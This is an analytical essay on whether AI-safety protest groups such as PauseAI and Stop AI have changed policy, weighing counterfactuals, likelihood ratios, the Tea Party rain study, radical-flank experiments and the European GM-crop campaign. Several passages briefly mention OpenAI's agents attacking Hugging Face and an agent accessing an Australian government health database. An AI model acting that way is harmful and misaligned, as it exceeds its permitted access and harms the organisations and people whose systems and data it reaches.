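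Much less money is available at home. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, or about $15 per person, compared with $557 billion, or more than $1,600 per person, in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total but 7% of the American one. A Chinese group that wanted to criticise AI developers would therefore be seeking money mainly from businesses, and most donations go to causes the state approves of, such as health and education.

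These figures support ChinaTalk's case, but the effects of money and politics are hard to separate. China has more than 500 billionaires, and any one of them could afford to fund a Chinese counterpart to PauseAI. The law would still stop the group from publicly pressing the government as PauseAI does in London. More money might pay for technical research, which the authorities tolerate, without creating a campaign.

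Most Chinese work on AI safety happens inside state-backed institutions such as Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which also develop models. The Beijing academy signed the Red Lines call, as did several prominent Chinese scientists. Their signatures may influence Chinese officials more than those of an outside group. But campaigners elsewhere cannot assume these institutions would criticise their own government for breaking a red line.

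### Agreements that governments reached without the campaigners

On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to discuss AI incidents, and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The two countries planned another exchange by November. Unlike the leaders' call and the Paris declaration, the arrangement involves both of the governments that matter most. It is also narrow, since officials can warn each other about an escaped system, but neither side has agreed to limit what its companies train.

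Campaigners were not part of these talks, and no campaign group can organise freely in both countries. Both governments had stronger reasons to talk than pressure from campaigners. OpenAI's agents had attacked an American company in July, and on 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that one had accessed a government database of health statistics. The same day, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An administration with that view is unlikely to have opened the channel because activists wanted an international agency.

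The Finnish and Norwegian call is a more plausible case of influence. It mentions capability thresholds and verification, which the Red Lines organisers had spent a year discussing with diplomats. However, its signatories cited recent incidents and warnings from scientists and technology executives. Officials could also have taken the idea of thresholds from companies' promises in Seoul in 2024, more than a year before the Red Lines call.

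## How to tell whether a movement has had an effect

The Finnish and Norwegian leaders might have written the same call even if nobody had campaigned for red lines. Most successes campaigners claim raise this doubt. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know what kind of success it was and what would probably have happened without the campaign.

### From activity to lower risk

| Level | Typical evidence | Why success here may not be enough |
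|---|---|---|
| Activity | Marches held, volunteers recruited, lawmakers briefed | Nobody outside the movement may notice |
| Attention | News reports, views, likes | People may dislike what they see, or forget it |
| Opinion | Polls | Voters may agree but care more about other things |
| Decisions | New laws and company rules | The rules may be weak, or companies may evade them |
| Lower risk | Safer systems, or fewer dangerous ones | Nobody can observe a disaster that did not happen |

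Pull the Plug's speech at a London AI conference in September 2026 won 153,000 likes on Instagram, but the group still had only about 300 members a month later. A campaign can also have an effect without being popular, so popularity is an unreliable measure. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked its tactics, but Social Change Lab credits it with making insulation a far more prominent issue, according to Transformer. The group announced that it had not achieved its goals, but more moderate groups then won changes in policy.

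A movement may win the decision it wants without making anyone safer. European campaigners against genetically modified crops won tight restrictions in the late 1990s, and by 2018 Europe grew less than 100,000 hectares of these crops a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. The campaigners got nearly everything they wanted, but if the approved crops are as safe as ordinary ones, as most scientists think, the restrictions prevented little harm. An AI campaign could have a similar result if it stopped a careful developer and let a careless one catch up.

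### What would have happened anyway

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the activity. For an uncertain event, this means comparing two probabilities. Suppose a bill has a 30% chance of passing without protests and a 40% chance with them. The protests add 10 percentage points, even if the bill passes. A campaigner who subtracts 30 from 100 and claims 70 points is wrongly assuming that the protests made passage certain. A researcher who estimated the influence of past protests against technologies made this mistake and corrected it after a reader pointed it out.

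Suppose a bill has a 40% chance of passing with protests and a 30% chance without them, and that protests never cause a bill to fail. Out of 100 such bills with protests, 40 would pass, including 30 that would have passed anyway. The other 10 would pass because of the protests, so if a bill passes, there is a 25% chance that the protests made the difference.

In practice nobody knows the first number, because several causes usually act at once. Checking dates can rule some of them out. For example, police in Detroit wrongfully arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a facial recognition system misidentified him. Waging Nonviolence (2025) describes his arrest as a rallying point for activists who forced cities like San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, eight months before the arrest, so the arrest cannot have helped bring it about, though activists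 may well deserve credit for the ban.

Selective reporting is harder to detect. If 20 groups each campaign for a different bill, and every bill has a 10% chance of passing whatever the groups do, then on average two bills will pass and two groups will publish impressive accounts of how they did it. A donor who reads only those accounts will conclude that campaigning works. Groups could reduce this problem by announcing their aims in advance and reporting on all of them. Another bias makes movements look less effective than they are. When protesters stop a technology early, people may later assume that it was never viable, while a protest that fails for years stays in the news.

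Effects can also arrive late. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes encouragement from the British campaigners who formed a committee against the slave trade in 1787. Parliament didn't ban the trade until 1807, so an evaluator in 1797 would have called the campaign a failure. Waiting longer to evaluate a movement captures delayed effects, but it also gives other causes more time to influence the outcome. A long wait is also little use to a donor who thinks the decisive period for AI will be over in five years.

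### The executives' endorsement of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for companies to pace AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Protesters had been demanding a slowdown since 2023, so they could plausibly claim some of the credit.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | Stop the AI Race and others march in San Francisco |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
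| 28 July | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei also signs |
| Shortly before 12 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and PauseAI protests in three European cities that week |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay |
| 17 September | Stop the AI Race marches past the Dreamforce conference |

The Dreamforce march came after Amodei's essay, so it could not have caused the essay. The timing also limits how much Coxon's resignation can explain, because Amodei had signed a statement about slowing down more than six weeks before the essay appeared. He had probably started work on such a detailed plan before Coxon left, though the resignation may have affected when he published it.

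| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The attack alarmed the executives | They cite it as a reason | Amodei cited it, but two months had passed |
| Employees pressed them | They respond to their own staff, soon after staff speak out | Amodei published within days of the resignation, and Altman told staff that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals |
| Protesters pressed them | They accept the protesters' demand, or at least answer it | Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training |
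| A slowdown suited their business | The leading company proposes it and its rivals object | Anthropic was ahead, but Altman and Musk agreed |

A likelihood ratio turns this kind of comparison into a change of belief. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if an explanation is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the explanation is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader initially sees a 20% chance that street protests had a real influence on the companies' position, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. She gives the endorsement a 60% chance if the protests had such influence. She still gives it a 50% chance if they had none, because the attack, the employees and the companies' commercial interests all made it more likely too.

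The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. Multiplying her odds by 1.2 gives 0.3, which is a probability of 23%, so the endorsement should barely change her estimate. The result depends mostly on how likely she thought the endorsement was without the protesters.

| Chance of the endorsement if protests had no influence | Likelihood ratio | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 23% |
| 30% | 2 | 33% |
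| 10% | 6 | 60% |

To justify the last row, she would have to explain why an attack by 700 AI agents and a revolt among safety researchers were so unlikely to produce the endorsement by themselves.

She can also use what Amodei wrote. Suppose that an executive who endorsed pacing would reject a halt to training 50% of the time if protesters had influenced him, and 80% of the time if they had not. The ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, which cuts her odds from 0.3 to about 0.19, a probability of 16%. That is slightly lower than when she started. A credible account from inside a company that executives had changed their plans because of the protests would be much stronger evidence. If such an account were ten times as likely if the protests had worked as if they had not, it would raise her probability from 16% to 65%.

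These figures cover only street protests. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" are also part of the wider movement, and some of them may have first read about the danger on forums such as LessWrong. The movement deserves considerably more credit for September if they are included, but that is no reason to think marches work.

### Rain at the Tea Party rallies

Researchers who study protest face the same difficulty. Protests tend to draw large crowds where many people already agree with them, so a later change in votes may reflect views people held before the march. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) uses the weather to address this problem. The Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009, and it rained on some of them.

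Rain on a given day is close to random, once researchers allow for how often it rains in each place at that time of year. Madestam and colleagues therefore compared counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain with similar counties that stayed dry. The two groups had voted much the same way in 2008, but rain cut attendance at the rallies by about half, so any later difference between the groups probably came from the rallies.

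| Outcome | Difference in places where it stayed dry |
|---|---|
| Local Tea Party organisers in 2010 | About 13% more |
| Attendance at the 2010 rallies | About double |
| Republican share of the county's vote for the House in 2010 | 1.6 percentage points higher |
| House members' votes in 2010 | About one more conservative vote out of 24 |

Dividing the extra Republican votes by the extra protesters gives about 12 votes per protester, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 21. The paper's estimate for the whole country, 3.2–5.8 million votes, works out at only about seven per protester, so the exact multiplier is not very reliable. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because when Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with rainfall on other dates from 1980 to 2008, no date produced as large a combined effect. They acknowledge that sunshine may also have brought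 more press coverage, which could have influenced voters regardless of crowd size.

The study is good evidence that a bigger protest can cause political change, not just reveal what people already think. The effects were local and did not fade, which suggests that people met at the rallies and went on to organise together. PauseAI can reasonably take this as support for using marches to recruit.

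AI protests are unlikely to have an effect of the same size. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended the Tea Party rallies, an average of 0.16% of a county's population. The same share of London's population would be more than 14,000 people, but PauseAI UK's marches have drawn a few hundred. Tea Party supporters could also vote for a sympathetic major party 18 months later, and Londoners who want a pause have no comparable choice.

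Irreplaceable's walkout in October 2026 took place in about 50 American cities and campuses on one day, so a researcher could try the same method on it. But if it rained in ten of them, the study would compare only ten places with forty, and the organisers would first have to produce an attendance figure for each place.

### Extreme tactics and moderate groups

Maxime Fournes of PauseAI thinks direct action would turn the public against everyone who campaigns on AI. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) provides some support for this view. It reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology site Psyciencia. Participants were less willing to support a movement whose members blocked highways or vandalised property than one that protested more mildly, whether the cause was on the left or the right. In five of the six experiments,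 participants who reacted badly to the tactics also gave less support to the movement's central cause. They considered the actions immoral, and so felt less connected to the people who took them.

Two of the same researchers then studied how a movement's more extreme part, its radical flank, affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), 2,772 people read about two groups. The first group had either mild or extreme tactics, and either a mild or an extreme agenda. The second was always the same moderate group.

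| Support for the moderate group | First group used mild tactics | First group used extreme tactics | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights experiment | 5.01 | 5.25 | 0.14 |
| Climate experiment | 69.3 | 73.2 | 0.14 |

The two experiments used different scales, but the moderate group's gain was equally small in both. Extreme tactics made the moderate group look more reasonable by contrast, but they reduced support for the group that used them by far more than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, that group's support fell by 0.95 points, about four times the moderate group's gain.

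An extreme agenda made no consistent difference. This counts against the argument, popular among campaigners, that demanding a permanent ban on AI will make a pause look moderate. On these results, Stop AI may have helped PauseAI by blocking OpenAI's doors, but probably not by asking for a ban.

Simpson and colleagues warn that their design favoured a positive result, because participants read about the second group immediately after the first. With a longer gap, people might confuse the two. Participants also had clear descriptions of two separate groups, which most people don't have for PauseAI and Stop AI. After the petrol bomb attack on Altman's home, a casual reader could easily have taken the suspect for a member of PauseAI, because he had reportedly posted on its public server. A company that wanted to discredit PauseAI would have reason to encourage that mistake.

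*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports less consistent results. In an experiment with 485 participants on a British campaign about university catering, a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In a second experiment, with 455 participants, on American opposition to fracking, its only effect was to reduce support for the radicals.

All these experiments share a limitation, which Ozden points out in *Feinberg et al., 2020*. Every participant read about a protest, but outside the laboratory most people never hear about a polite one. Suppose a lawful march reaches one million people and persuades 2% of them, while a road blockade reaches ten million and persuades 0.5%. The march gains 20,000 supporters and the blockade gains 50,000. Ozden's argument holds only if the blockade persuades more people than it repels. If it instead loses 0.5% of those it reaches,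 the extra publicity loses the movement 50,000 supporters.

There is some evidence from Britain that disruptive groups can increase support for moderate ones. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway for a week in November 2022. Within two weeks, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. But the study wasn't randomised, and people who followed news of the blockade may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. Friends of the Earth had also been well known for decades, while few people had heard of any AI group that could benefit in the same way.

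### Europe's protests against genetically modified crops

Some supporters of AI protests look to the small European campaign against GM crops, which beat a powerful industry. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several governments imposed national bans, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products. The European Union approved no new GM crops for several years from 1999. Field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, partly because activists had destroyed crops and made trials more expensive to guard.

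The researcher who corrected the probability estimates also spent 70–80 hours on this history and surveyed six historians, then estimated that protests had raised the chance of the moratorium by 30–50 percentage points. The researcher had taken part in AI protests, and the range is a judgment that no experiment can check. Public fear also had other sources. Mad cow disease frightened Europeans about food in 1996, and scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997. Neither had much to do with GM crops, but both made people more suspicious of scientists and food companies.

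The comparison with GM crops is useful because they had caused no disaster and the protests against them were often small. In one, activists dressed as superheroes got into the headquarters of Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, and attracted a lot of press coverage. But anti-GM campaigners had advantages that AI campaigners lack. Green parties sat in several European governments, and each country could refuse GM crops on its own. Shoppers could choose other food at no extra cost, which gave supermarkets a reason to give in. People who use a chatbot every day, by contrast, might miss it, though a pause on training new models would let them keep using it.

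Critics of the comparison mainly object that AI companies can spend much more on lobbying than the seed companies did, and that governments regard AI as essential to national power. One critic therefore thought that railways were a better comparison than crops. That critic also worried that politicians who hear only that the public is afraid will restrict useful AI along with dangerous AI. The researcher replied in early 2024 that actual lobbying on AI was probably no greater than the biotechnology industry's had been, and that governments had given up strategically important technologies before.

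The critic has since proved more accurate about money. Biotechnology companies spent a little over $140 million on lobbying in the United States from 1998 to 2003, while Leading the Future alone started with more than $100 million. On the other hand, the researcher was pessimistic mainly because no politicians in power seemed to support a pause. By late 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had introduced a bill for one, although neither belonged to the president's party.

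### Support and salience

Slower AI development has widespread support in polls. thezvi relays figures from David Shor, an American pollster who works mainly for Democrats. In Shor's polling, most voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job losses within five to ten years (80%) and that it could threaten humanity's survival (64%). Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after being reminded of competition from China. In another national poll, nearly 8 in 10 Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development.

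Readers saw these figures in social media posts that gave neither the sample sizes nor the full questions. The wording could matter a lot. "Slowing or stopping" combines people who want companies to be a bit more careful with people who want a permanent ban. Anyone who thinks a disaster is possible, however unlikely, may also agree with the phrase "could pose a threat".

Transformer reported that in the Ada Lovelace Institute's most recent survey of the British public, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. People who want regulation do not necessarily want model training to stop.

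Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. In October 2026 Shor ranked AI 22nd out of 39 issues by importance to voters, about level with crime. He also said its salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year.

Salience, or how much voters care about an issue, matters as well as opinion because lawmakers respond to people who might change their vote. Suppose that 700 out of 1,000 voters want a pause and 300 oppose it, but only 10 of the supporters would switch candidates over it, compared with 20 of the opponents. A lawmaker who backs the pause agrees with the majority but gains 10 votes and loses 20. If salience then rises so that 5% on each side would switch, she gains 35 votes and loses 15. A campaign can therefore succeed without changing anybody's opinion, by getting people who already agree with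 it to care more.

How important AI appears to be to voters can depend heavily on the survey question. In an earlier American survey, fewer than 0.5% named AI as the most important political issue, but just as few named Medicare or Social Security, which hardly any politician would dare to cut. AI looked far more important in the November exit poll, but that poll combined AI with data centres, so some voters may have been thinking about a data centre near their home. They also did not have to rank AI against 38 other issues.

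thezvi attributes the sudden rise in attention mainly to the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. That leaves little room for protests as the cause, though earlier campaigning seems to have affected who was ready to act. According to thezvi, Casar was persuaded of the extinction risk by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. At a meeting in Washington that autumn, about six members of Congress came in to ask him questions such as how much time was left. The events made them want answers, and Soares had spent years preparing some.

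### Research on AI advocacy

A 2025 study of AI advocacy by Social Change Lab, quoted in Transformer, concluded that most of this work had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". The study argued that social movements might suit a technology that develops quickly and unpredictably, because they could press companies and governments to be as cautious as the public wants. This is a reasonable case for trying protest, but it doesn't measure what AI protests have achieved.

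Social Change Lab accepts that such measurements are scarce. When it sought a grant for experiments on AI messages, it warned that without them campaigners would continue "operating without empirical evidence on effective strategies". It had an interest in saying so, but the published evidence is thin. In an experiment by the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risk, people who saw media coverage of the danger from AI became more supportive of a pause. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov found that support for a pause held up fairly well when it worded the question in different ways.

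Neither result concerns protest, and a news report featuring a famous scientist may persuade people who would ignore the same argument on a placard. The opinions people give straight after reading an article may also change by the next election.

### Do small protests discredit the cause?

Some people who share PauseAI's fears think its protests do harm. They worry that many people will first hear about AI extinction risk from 30 strangers with placards and then associate it with cranks. A passer-by learns little from a placard and cannot tell that eminent scientists share the concern. AI companies could also exploit the public's association of protest with vandalism and violence.

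An organiser replied that this fear of a backlash was baseless and that small protests were the only way to get to big ones. Organisers who hand out leaflets report that between a quarter and a half of the people they talk to are open to the argument about extinction. According to one of them, the people who are most sceptical at first have mistaken the campaigners for supporters of AI, while the strongest objections come from people who think social change is impossible. A British protester added that politicians sometimes ask lobbyists why nobody is protesting if the issue is so important. These reports come from people who want protests to work, and people put off by a protest probably wouldn't have stopped to talk to them.

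The claim about size is too strong. A critic who had been involved in protests against an American copyright bill and a new railway station in Stuttgart said that both grew large without a long run of tiny protests first. Another participant replied that the Stuttgart protesters could draw on decades of environmental campaigning in the region. Germany also had mass protests after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, while countries with weaker anti-nuclear movements reacted much less.

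AI movements have since provided an example for each side. When the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation alarmed people in 2026, PauseAI already had chapters they could join. But Irreplaceable organised its national walkout within three months of its founding, without first spending years on small AI protests. Its founders did, however, have plenty of experience from unions and the climate movement.

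Neither the research on extreme tactics nor the Tea Party study shows whether a very small protest is better than none. A lawful protest by 30 people is not extreme, and the Tea Party study compared larger rallies with smaller ones. Researchers could test the question directly by showing some people a report about AI risk that mentions a small protest, showing others the same report without the mention, and asking both groups a month later how seriously they take the danger. PauseAI could run a cheaper version by handing out the same leaflet at the same station, with placards on some days and without them on others. It would have to question people who walked past as well as those who stopped, since a count of sign-ups would miss everyone the placards had driven away.
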